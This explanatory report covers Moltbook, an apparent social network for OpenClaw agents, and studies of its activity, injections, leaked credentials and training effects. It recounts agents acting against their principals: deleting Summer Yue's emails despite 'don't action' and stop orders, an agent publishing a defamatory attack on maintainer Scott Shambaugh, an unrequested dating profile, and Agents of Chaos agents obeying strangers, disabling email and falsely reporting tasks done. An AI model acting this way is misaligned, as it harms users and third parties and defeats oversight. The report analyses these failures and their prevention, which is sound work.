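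No one has documented an attacker using the database to plant instructions. But an attacker didn't need the database to try, because anyone could register an account and post a prompt injection. The open tables also made it possible to rewrite other accounts' posts and tamper with votes. The fixes prevented that, but agents continued to read strangers' posts. Four days later, Moltbook cut the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes.

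## February to May 2026: what researchers measured on Moltbook

Moltbook's posts were public and timestamped, so researchers could study the site without its cooperation. The viral screenshots had not settled whether agents were acting by themselves or writing what their owners told them to. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing used the timestamps to investigate this. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first fourteen days, up to 10 February.

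### The timing test

An agent that visits the site on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, but owners who tell their agents to post do so whenever they have time or an idea. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each account's posts, which is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, how far they tend to stray from the average) divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average lets accounts that post hourly be compared with accounts that post daily.

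If one account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours between posts, the average is 4.0 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, and the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. If another leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours, the average is also 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.7 hours and the coefficient is about 1.7. The first account looks like it posts on a timer, and the second looks like somebody who posted four times in half an hour and came back the next day.

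Li labelled accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as ambiguous. The test needs at least five posts, which only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had. Li labelled 15.3% of those autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous.

Li then looked for the earliest posts on six themes that had attracted attention: consciousness, the lobster religion, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and the phrase "my human". None clearly began with an autonomous account. Three began with irregular accounts and one with an ambiguous account, and Li could not classify the timing of the other two. Li traced "my human" to Moltbook's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

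The comments were even more lopsided. Four accounts wrote 32% of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected by 5 February, posting almost all of theirs on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator was running scripts for all four. Li's collection covered only part of the site, which had 3.86 million comments by 10 February. But in a separate study with a larger collection, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that two of the same four accounts wrote about 18% of 1.8 million comments. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the site's instructions had limited agents to 100 comments a day since 31 January, so Moltbook evidently wasn't enforcing the limit.

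### Why a timer can look irregular

Regular timing is good evidence of automation, because few people post on the half hour all day and night for a week, but irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of how Moltbook's agents wrote about themselves, lists ordinary reasons why an agent's timing might be irregular. The agent may respond to a mention, retry after hitting a rate limit, visit the site without posting, or stop because its owner's laptop has shut down or its tokens have run out.

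An agent can fall outside Li's autonomous group simply because it doesn't post on every visit. If an agent visits every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits, its expected coefficient is the square root of 1 − 0.5, or about 0.71. To get a coefficient below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. Random skipping can't raise the coefficient above 1.0, so it can explain many of the ambiguous accounts but not the human-influenced ones.

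Moltbook's outage of about 44 hours after the database exposure could explain some of those. An agent that left nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score 1.5, well inside the human-influenced group. Even an agent that posted every four hours for the whole fortnight, apart from the outage, would score just over 1.0. Li describes removing only gaps under one second from the calculation. This problem affects only accounts that posted both before and after the outage, and it is unclear how many did.

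Li's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. The share of accounts that looked autonomous was 47.9% from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% over the fortnight. The outage may not account for the whole difference, because owners also have less time to interrupt a regular pattern in a shorter period.

Moltbook also changed its instructions to agents on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, from visiting every four hours to visiting every 30 minutes. An agent that followed both instructions perfectly, with ten gaps of each length, would score about 0.78.

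Missing data could have the same effect as skipped visits. Li describes the collection as complete, but *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) lists another researcher's dataset with 760,000 posts up to 9 February, more than three times as many. That dataset may include duplicates that Li's collection counted only once, or posts that Moltbook later deleted. If Li's collection missed posts, some accounts that posted steadily would appear to have long, uneven gaps.

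Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample. They found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running in early March. Yet these accounts typically left less than four minutes between actions, and the busiest recorded 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. Their test included comments and used a cutoff of 0.7, so it isn't a repeat of Li's, but it shows that bursts of activity can come from a script. Scripts fall outside the two categories Li set out to separate, since a script may publish text that a person wrote once, without any model making a decision.

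### The shutdown as an experiment

Li checked the timing labels against other signs of human involvement, including promotional language, reports of completed tasks and forced talk about being an AI. These signs had no significant association with timing (0.04 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The characteristics of the owners' X accounts didn't match the timing either.

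Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals, but it means the content does not support the timing labels. Li also found groups of posts that came entirely from irregular accounts, including 118 identical posts offering to trade votes, and considers this independent support for the labels, but identical posts are just as likely to come from a script.

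The main support for the method therefore comes from the shutdown. After the token reset, owners had to enter a new token before their agents could post again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

But agents on a heartbeat needed new tokens too, so the accounts that returned soonest belonged to owners who noticed the reset and acted on it. Those owners may also have prompted their agents more often, or they may have entered the token and let the agents post on their heartbeat. The experiment may therefore measure how closely owners were paying attention rather than who chose the posts.

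The comparison has other weaknesses. Any agent that returned early and had posted before the shutdown had a gap of nearly two days in its record, which would make it look irregular whoever controlled it. The 36.9% is also inconsistent with Li's own overall figure of 54.8%. Elsewhere in the paper, Li draws the opposite conclusion, explaining the high autonomous share after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before their human operators.

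The date of the restart is doubtful. Li gives the shutdown as 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours, not 44. Li and colleagues recorded no interactions on 1 February and 163,976 on 2 February, and *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of replies on the site, found a gap of 41.7 hours. The site therefore probably reopened on 2 February, at about the time of day Li gives. If Li's analysis used 3 February, its "first six hours" began a day late.

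The finding about the six viral themes is also weaker than it sounds, because only four of them began with accounts whose timing Li could classify. Since 15.3% of classifiable accounts were autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

Li searched for keywords to find where trends began, but the first match wasn't necessarily the post that started the trend. The earliest "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an untrained system and consistent with careful human writing, but language models routinely produce text like this.

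Li also notes that most of the themes became less common after the restart. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, which Li takes as evidence that people had been producing them. But the fad may have faded on its own, and tens of thousands of new accounts had arrived in the meantime. The phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, even though Li attributes the phrase to the site's instructions.

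Li acknowledges having no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted against which to test the labels. According to the author's note, Li finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and errors may remain.

The timing of activity is also an ambiguous clue to human involvement. Brach and colleagues cite a study that found that most activity took place during North American and European working hours and took this as a sign of human prompting. But many agents ran on personal computers, and an agent's heartbeat doesn't run while its computer is asleep, so unprompted activity could follow the same pattern.

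Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, found that all but eight controlled a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion conflicts with the evidence that one operator ran Li's four accounts. It also relies too heavily on the X accounts, 71% of which had a default picture and no biography. One person with many throwaway accounts would look like many separate owners.

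Timing can therefore show that some accounts ran automatically, but the 54.8% is not an estimate of how many accounts people steered, let alone how many posts people wrote. More than four fifths of accounts had too few posts to classify. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studied about 47,000 early posts, had called the question of who wrote them "fundamentally ambiguous". Li tried to overturn that judgment, but the evidence still supports it.

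### Whether the agents held conversations

Other researchers studied how the accounts interacted, regardless of who was behind them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), by David Holtz of Columbia Business School, covers the first three and a half days, before the shutdown. Holtz linked each agent to every agent it had replied to and found that two agents were, on average, about three links apart, much as on a human social network. But a network can have short paths without any conversation, for example when thousands of agents reply to the same popular posts.

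Of the 115,031 comments, 93.5% received no reply, and the deepest thread had only five levels. About a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven texts accounted for 16.1% of everything on the site.

*Fast Response or Silence* found a similar pattern in 223,316 comments. Only 9.6% received a reply, and half of those replies came within five seconds. Agents almost never returned to a comment later.

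Researchers disagreed more about reciprocity, which measures how often agents have replied to the agents that replied to them.

| Study | Period | Posts | Comments | Posts with a comment | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 94.6% | 19.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | 81% | Not reported |
| Ning Li | 27 January–10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | Not reported | 1.1% |
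| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 40.4% | 3.3% |

Ning Li's 1.1% figure for mutual links is almost certainly too low. Li counted a link only when an agent commented under another agent's post, whereas Holtz also counted replies to comments. So when an agent replied to a commenter under its own post, the reply made the link mutual in Holtz's count but not in Li's.

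Li also had complete threads for only 11.6% of the site's comments, and 39% of the comments collected had no author name. A mutual link shows up only if the data include both directions, so missing comments make reciprocity look lower than it is. Li's fourteen days of data contained fewer links than Holtz's three and a half.

The fall from 19.7% to 3.3% is probably at least partly real. Holtz's data end before the accounts that commented on thousands of strangers' posts were most active, and each such comment adds a link that nobody is likely to return. Comparisons with people depend on which site a researcher picks, since the studies cite human rates between 20% and 70%. The 22% for Twitter, which is close to Holtz's figure, counts people who follow each other rather than people who reply to each other.

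Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% in the week after Moltbook told agents to visit every 30 minutes. Agents published far more posts, and the number of comments did not keep up.

### Whether agents influenced each other

Li and colleagues asked whether agents changed through contact with other agents, the way people pick up habits and norms from a community. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, so they could measure whether an agent's writing moved towards or away from other posts.

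After the first few days, the average position of all posts hardly changed from day to day, though individual posts still differed greatly. Agents with at least ten posts drifted only slightly between the first and second halves of their posting history, and in no common direction.

To test the effect of votes, the researchers divided an agent's history into groups of, for example, ten posts. They compared the most and least popular 30% of each group with the next group and found that it was not closer to the popular posts. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same results, so they found no sign that agents were learning what the community liked.

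They also compared an agent's posts from before and after it commented on someone else's post. The agent's later writing did not move closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

These tests had limited power to detect influence. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, more than half of all posts received no upvotes, so the "popular" posts in a group may often have been no more popular than the rest. Comparing twenty posts before a comment with twenty after it requires an account that posted at least forty times in under two weeks. Such accounts are the most likely to be running a script, which wouldn't adapt to other accounts.

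Li and colleagues also found no lasting leaders. Each day a few agents received far more attention than the rest, but they were not the same agents from one day to the next. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Both findings can hold because attention can be concentrated every day without staying on the same accounts.

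Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid references. They concluded that the agents had no shared memory of which users were influential. But roughly a third of posts normally received a comment after 5 February, so many of the requests may have gone unread.

The most useful explanation of these results comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that agents followed the steps in Moltbook's checklist and mostly ignored general encouragement, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became a step. On 8 February the site limited what new agents could do, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the agent that wrote the post never commented. Replying under one's own post was not part of the checklist's basic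 routine.

The studies therefore measured a particular set of instructions as well as the models following them. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had no persistent memory between sessions, but OpenClaw keeps memory files. An agent remembered an acquaintance on Moltbook only if it wrote the name down and read it again. A checklist that told agents to do both might have produced quite different figures.

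The researchers also disagree about whether submolts kept to their subjects. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 fixed categories and found that 92.5% of the 863 submolts they analysed covered nearly everything. In m/chess, for example, posts were about everything except chess. Brach and colleagues, who used software to find the topics in the posts, reported that 93% of posts in m/security were about security.

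Brach and colleagues looked at only the 15 busiest submolts in the first 12 days, while the other study included hundreds of small ones over 40 days. The categories probably matter too, because a post about securing an AI agent can count as either security or AI.

All these comparisons with human sites are also weakened by uncertainty about how much people were involved. Li and colleagues assume that no people took part in the interaction, while Ning Li argues that people influenced most of the accounts that could be classified. If Ning Li is even partly right, the other studies describe a mixture of agents, scripts and people. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how accounts wrote about their identity, acknowledges that it didn't verify that its accounts were non-human. Its busiest author published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes.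 That rate is good evidence that the account was automated, but it is little evidence about the quieter accounts.

### Prompt injections and risky instructions

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found prompt injections in 2.6% of the Moltbook content they examined, according to Ning Li. Zerhoudi and colleagues put Simula's sample at 19,802 posts, which would mean roughly 500 posts contained an injection. Simula rated the risk from the site as critical.

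A small share of posts can expose a large share of agents to injections. If 2.6% of posts carried an injection, an agent that read 20 random posts would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one. Over six such visits in a day, the chance would be about 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because Moltbook's feed wasn't random and low-ranked spam may have reached few agents. The 2.6% figure also doesn't measure how many agents obeyed an injection, or how many posts only quoted one as a warning.

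Manik and Wang's study of 39,026 posts found a much larger figure. About 18% of the posts contained language that urged readers to act, according to a summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues. This category is far broader than prompt injection, and may include posts that recommend a useful command as well as posts that tell agents to hand over their keys. The 18% therefore measures how often agents met instructions from strangers, whether or not those instructions were harmful.

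Manik and Wang also reported that toxic responses were rare and suggested that the agents regulated one another, as people do in a community with norms. The voting data gives little support to that suggestion. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and nearly 3.2 million upvotes on posts, and found that agents almost never disagreed in their replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found material that a working moderation system should have removed, including templates for guessing the passwords of remote computers.

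Brach and colleagues suggest that the posts are also polite because developers train language models to be agreeable. They classified 66.6% of posts as neutral, 19.5% as positive and 13.9% as negative, and anger was the main emotion in only 63 of about 232,000 posts. These figures measure sentiment rather than toxicity, but a filter for slurs and other banned terms also removed only 91 of nearly 2.7 million pieces of text. Simula reported widespread hostility to humans, but its sample was much smaller, and positive sentiment had fallen by 43% in the site's first three days. Neither result is strong evidence about security, because a politely worded prompt injection can still work.

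### Secrets that agents published

Brach and colleagues built their dataset from 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments published between 27 January and 7 February. Several other collections were already available, including one with more than 2.7 million posts that was still growing, but theirs was the first to remove personal information systematically. While removing it, they found that agents had been posting secrets publicly.

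Their software flagged 48 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 140 possible passwords and seven possible seed phrases (lists of words that restore a cryptocurrency wallet). It also masked 2,176 email addresses and 3,240 phone numbers. The software matched patterns without testing whether anything worked, so some of the matches were probably false alarms or invented examples. It would also have missed keys in other formats.

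Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in their larger collection and confirmed that 3,529 had transaction histories. People share addresses to receive payments, so an address is not secret like a password. A working password or seed phrase in a post was a more serious leak, because anyone reading the forum could copy it.

### Training a model on Moltbook

Developers collect training text from the public web, so Moltbook's posts could end up in future models. Brach and colleagues tested what this might do by further training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the posts. They trained it at three levels, with one, two and three passes through the data, and allowed larger changes to the model at each level. They then trained copies of the model on an equal number of Reddit posts.

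They measured factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. To measure alignment, they asked the models open-ended questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes and had another model score the answers from 1 to 100. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow kind of bad material can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

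| Training data | Level | TruthfulQA score | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 36.6% | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 23.1% | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 21.2% | 80.0 |
| Moltbook | High | 18.7% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Low | 20.9% | 92.5 |
| Reddit | Medium | 21.3% | 75.0 |
| Reddit | High | 21.4% | 86.9 |

The highest level of training on Moltbook posts cut the TruthfulQA score by almost half, while Reddit posts cut it by about 41%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training on social media posts of any kind, including posts presumably written by people.

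The alignment results are less clear. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline, but the model with the most Moltbook training scored 92.5, almost the same as the original. Only the medium level of training produced a large drop, and its margin of error is about 15 points. The medium level also did worst with Reddit data. These results don't show that Moltbook posts make a model more hostile, but the experiment is too small to rule it out.

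The researchers used one model, one factual test and one judge. Further training on a single source also differs from ordinary pretraining, where Moltbook would be a tiny part of the data. The researchers recommend that developers treat the site's text like other unfiltered social media, but also screen it for leaked credentials and for the many links back to Moltbook.

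## February 2026: agents that acted beyond their owners' instructions

Researchers could see what agents posted on Moltbook but not what their owners had told them to do. Three cases from February are clearer because the owners later described their instructions. As far as anyone knows, none of the three involved an attacker.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenClaw, which she ran on a Mac mini, had handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble when she connected her much larger real inbox. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked the agent to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

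The agent started deleting emails. Yue, who was away from the computer, typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", according to HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day*. The deletions continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, she wrote on X, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all its processes there.

Reports disagree about how many emails Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, gives "hundreds". A few hundred is more plausible than the whole inbox, because Yue would have had little reason to run to the computer if the inbox had already been empty. HackerNoon describes the emails as "bulk-trashed".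 If so, she could probably have recovered them, since mail services usually keep deleted messages for a while.

Yue blamed context compaction, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes. The emails that an agent opens during a long task eventually fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw then compresses the conversation to make room and continues.

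An instruction the owner typed once, before the work began, is in the oldest part of the conversation. If the compressed version records that the owner wants old emails archived or deleted, but leaves out that the agent should wait for approval, then on its next call the model receives a request to clean up an inbox with no sign that it has to ask first.

As a safeguard, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files before compressing a conversation (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). But the model has to recognise which information is important. Rules the owner writes in AGENTS.md are safer from compaction because OpenClaw loads that file on every turn.

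Yue's explanation therefore fits how the software works, but it is her own diagnosis. A model can also disregard a condition that is still in its context, and only the transcript could show which happened.

Compaction would also explain why the weeks of testing went well. If, for illustration, an average email takes up 500 tokens and the model's context window holds 200,000, about 400 emails would fill it. A test inbox with a few dozen emails would never come close, so the trial tested whether the agent would follow the instruction, but not whether it would still have the instruction after reading several hundred emails.

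OpenClaw's queue, which allows only one run at a time in each session, is a more likely reason than compaction for the agent ignoring Yue's orders to stop. If the queue held her messages until the current run finished, the model would not have received them while it was deleting emails. Compaction doesn't explain the failure because the orders were the newest messages in the conversation. Killing the processes worked because it shut down the program that carried out the model's tool calls.

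Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". She had wanted only suggestions, but she had given the agent access to an account where it could delete emails, and the only safeguard against that was a sentence in the chat.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, had found a small way to speed it up. He described the change in detail on GitHub and labeled it "Good first issue", which marks tasks the project sets aside so that beginners can learn how to contribute. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that writing the description took him longer than making the change would have.

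A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, submitted the change. Willison (2026) noticed that its profile had the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji typical of OpenClaw agents. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every contribution, so Shambaugh closed the request, noting that the task was for human contributors.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on the agent's own blog, lists what the agent did next. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's past contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that improved performance. One had made a piece of code 25% faster, while the agent claimed 36% for its own change. It then published a blog post attacking him and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. According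 to the log, all this happened within two hours of the agent submitting its code.

The attack was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title. According to the post, he had closed the request because he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact and used personal information the agent had found online.

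The post's central comparison was weak. The two percentages came from different changes, and the maintainers later concluded that the agent's improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the type of machine to be worth making, so they would have rejected it from a human contributor as well.

The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica published an article with made-up quotations attributed to him, which an AI tool had generated, then retracted it and apologised.

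Readers who knew only the post had no easy way to check it. The agent had produced it in minutes or hours, and Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a reply. He had been following OpenClaw and knew at once that an AI agent was behind the attack, but he doubts that the next targets will be as well prepared.

### How far the owner steered the agent

The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The owner had taken some of the usual precautions, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't expose the owner's personal data. These precautions did not protect the people whose projects the agent contacted.

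The owner had told the agent to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the results. The owner had also told it to set up its own scheduled jobs for "almost everything", including checking for replies on GitHub, and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its contributions, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. In the denial, the owner wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest a missing "not". By the owner's account, their only reaction to the criticism was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the owner never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and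 quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The published version described the agent as "important" and "a scientific programming God". It also included instructions to have strong opinions, to push back, to "champion free speech" and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The section on rules contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, and the line "Everything else is fair game."

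Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It was a plain description of a stubborn character, and he found no jailbreaks, the elaborate tricks people often use to get around a model's training and make it misbehave.

It is less clear who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes and read as if a person wrote them, while others resemble AI writing. OpenClaw's default version instructs the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and the owner claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook and may have picked up some of its manner there.

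In the last of his posts on the case, Shambaugh gives his own estimates of how the attack came about.

| Explanation | His estimate | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without the owner's direction | 75% | Speed, AI-like prose, invented facts, a later apology, the SOUL.md | Much of it depends on an anonymous owner's account |
| The owner ordered or approved it | 20% | The owner could message the agent at any time and waited six days to come forward | No record of such a message |
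| A person wrote it, or had a chatbot write it, and posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before | The account worked day and night for 59 hours |

Strong evidence counts against the last explanation, that a person was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh used the account's public activity to show that it had worked at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning and published the attack eight hours into that period. He cites Ning Li's figure of about 54% for Moltbook in favor of the explanation, but that figure rests on the disputed timing test and adds little support.

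The evidence is much weaker on whether the owner ordered the attack. A one-line message telling the agent to hit back would have left no trace on GitHub, and the 59 hours of activity would look the same either way. The SOUL.md that the owner published matches one on the agent's blog, apart from some missing lines at the end, but the owner could also post to that blog, so the match isn't independent confirmation. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) rightly keeps "allegedly" in its title for the incident.

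A cryptocurrency token called RATHBUN appeared one or two hours after the story began to spread on the forum Hacker News. The owner could have profited from the publicity, but Shambaugh thinks strangers probably created the token, as they had done with OpenClaw's name.

Shambaugh argues that whether the owner ordered the post matters little to the person attacked. If the owner did, OpenClaw made targeted harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace. If not, an agent attacked someone who stood in the way of its task. The difference does matter for prevention, because screening owners or making them liable could deter someone from ordering an attack but would do less about an owner who doesn't know one is possible.

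Even if the owner's account is true, the agent did not clearly go against its instructions. The owner had told it to respond without asking, to blog about its work and not to back down. The post broke only the rule against being an asshole, which a model could easily reconcile with the instruction to "call things out".

Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. By the time he published his last post on the case, the account was no longer active.

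### Jack Luo's dating profile

MoltMatch began as an experimental dating site where agents looked for partners for their owners. The company Nectar AI then made its own version at a different address. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report of 13 February, Jack Luo discovered that his OpenClaw agent was screening potential dates for him there.

Luo had set up the agent because he "wanted to explore its capabilities", and had told it to join Moltbook "and other platforms". He hadn't asked for a dating profile, but his instruction didn't exclude one. A human assistant who knew Luo would probably have checked with him before advertising him to strangers. The agent had only the phrase "other platforms" to go on, at a time when sites for agents were opening every few days, many with names similar to Moltbook's.

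The case was less urgent because the agent had not deleted anything or publicly attacked anyone. Luo still had no match when AFP wrote about him, which suggests that the profile was still up. The report relies on his memory of what he told the agent. Without the transcript, it is impossible to rule out that he gave a more specific instruction or approved a question from the agent without reading it closely.

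The same site had caused a more serious problem for June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Photographs of her appeared on the profile of "June Wu", which had nine matches and ranked third among the "most wanted" on Nectar AI's version. Chong told AFP that she had no agent and didn't use dating apps. In *Hot bots*, the same report as published by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, she called the discovery "really shocking". AFP didn't establish whether an agent or a person chose the pictures, but the site had accepted the profile without making sure that Chong had agreed to it.

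### Agents of Chaos

These three accounts depend on what owners remembered or chose to reveal. *Agents of Chaos* has better records, because Shapira and colleagues ran the agents themselves and published full logs of the Discord conversations. The team, led from Northeastern University, set up six OpenClaw agents and had twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks in February.

Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage and had an email account. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it on Discord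 or by email.

The researchers could use the agents normally or try to break them. They impersonated other people, used social pressure, tried to make the agents waste resources, and planted instructions in documents and in the agents' memory.

The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. Some got stuck in loops that used up resources, or stopped working when they received too many demands. Unsafe practices and defamatory claims about a person also spread from one agent to another. In the worst cases, agents took destructive actions on their own systems or lost partial control of them to someone else.

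One failure resembles Yue's case, although no message was lost. During a dispute over keeping some information confidential, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its entire email client. It could no longer use its email, and it never properly checked that the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One claimed to have deleted confidential data that was still accessible. An owner who relies on an agent's reports, as Rathbun's owner did, would not notice such a failure.

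Five other case studies describe attempts that failed. In one, an agent recognised a prompt injection sent to several agents as a policy violation. In another, an agent refused to help forge an email's sender. In a third, an agent wouldn't edit data files directly when it was supposed to use a program's interface. The last two cover a failed attempt at social engineering and agents that coordinated over a suspicious request to look through their configuration files.

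The eleven failures and five failed attempts don't show how often attacks succeed, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose which cases to describe. One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The results can't be used to compare Kimi and Claude either, because the agents using them were on different servers and dealt with different people. Later benchmarks used fixed sets of attacks to measure differences between models.

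The set-up was riskier than a careful owner's would be, because nothing restricted the agents' tools. But each agent was confined to a virtual machine that held nobody's personal files, so it could reach much less than an agent on a family laptop could.

The agents in the study did surprisingly little without being told. Even when Ash's owner instructed it to act autonomously, it kept asking for detailed instructions. The heartbeat and scheduled jobs often failed to run until the researchers updated OpenClaw on 10 February. Even after the update, no agent set up ongoing work for itself without explicit instructions. According to Shapira and colleagues, getting the agents to act autonomously was closer to traditional programming than people might expect.

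This fits what Rathbun's owner described. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break because its owner had told it to create and manage its own scheduled jobs. The study suggests that an agent is unlikely to reach such a situation unless somebody has set it up to work alone, though it doesn't show that the owner ordered the attack on Shambaugh.

### Four kinds of cause

News reports often called these agents "rogue", a label that covered very different failures. The table gives the main cause of each.

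| Case | Main cause | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Lost instruction | An email account that the agent could read but not delete from |
| Luo's dating profile | Misread instruction | A list of the sites the agent could join |
| The disabled email client in *Agents of Chaos* | Misread instruction | Approval before any change that is hard to undo |
| Agents that followed non-owners in *Agents of Chaos* | Obedience to a stranger | Checks on who sent a message, and fewer tools in shared chats |
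| The attack on Shambaugh | The owner's careless set-up | Approval before publishing anything about a real person |

Better models should misread fewer instructions. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at Level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at that level can carry out well-defined tasks such as sending an email but can't reliably tell when a task is beyond it or when to hand a decision back to its owner. A model that was better at recognizing these limits might have asked Luo about the dating profile and left the email client alone.

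A better model would help much less with a lost instruction, because no model can follow a sentence that is missing from its context. A better model could guess that deleting hundreds of emails calls for confirmation, but it would have to guess on every such task. Rules in files that OpenClaw reloads survive compaction, and restricting the agent's access works regardless of what is in the model's context.

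Obeying a stranger is similar to falling for prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't have to hide anything. In the Northeastern study, people wrote to the agents through the channels set up for that purpose. Discord users choose their own display names, so a name doesn't prove who is writing. The gateway could compare the sender's account with the owner's, but the model receives only the text that the gateway gives it.

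Every case in the table could be called a "careless set-up", since each owner had given the agent more power than the task needed. The label is most useful where the agent mostly followed its files and its owner's instructions, as appears to have happened in the Rathbun case. A more capable model might have written a more convincing attack in that case, unless its training led it to refuse.

### Who is responsible

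Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and they distinguish an agent's owner from the provider of its model. The provider affects what the agent does through training, and the owner does so through files, settings and permissions. The OpenClaw project sets the defaults, and websites decide what agents can publish.

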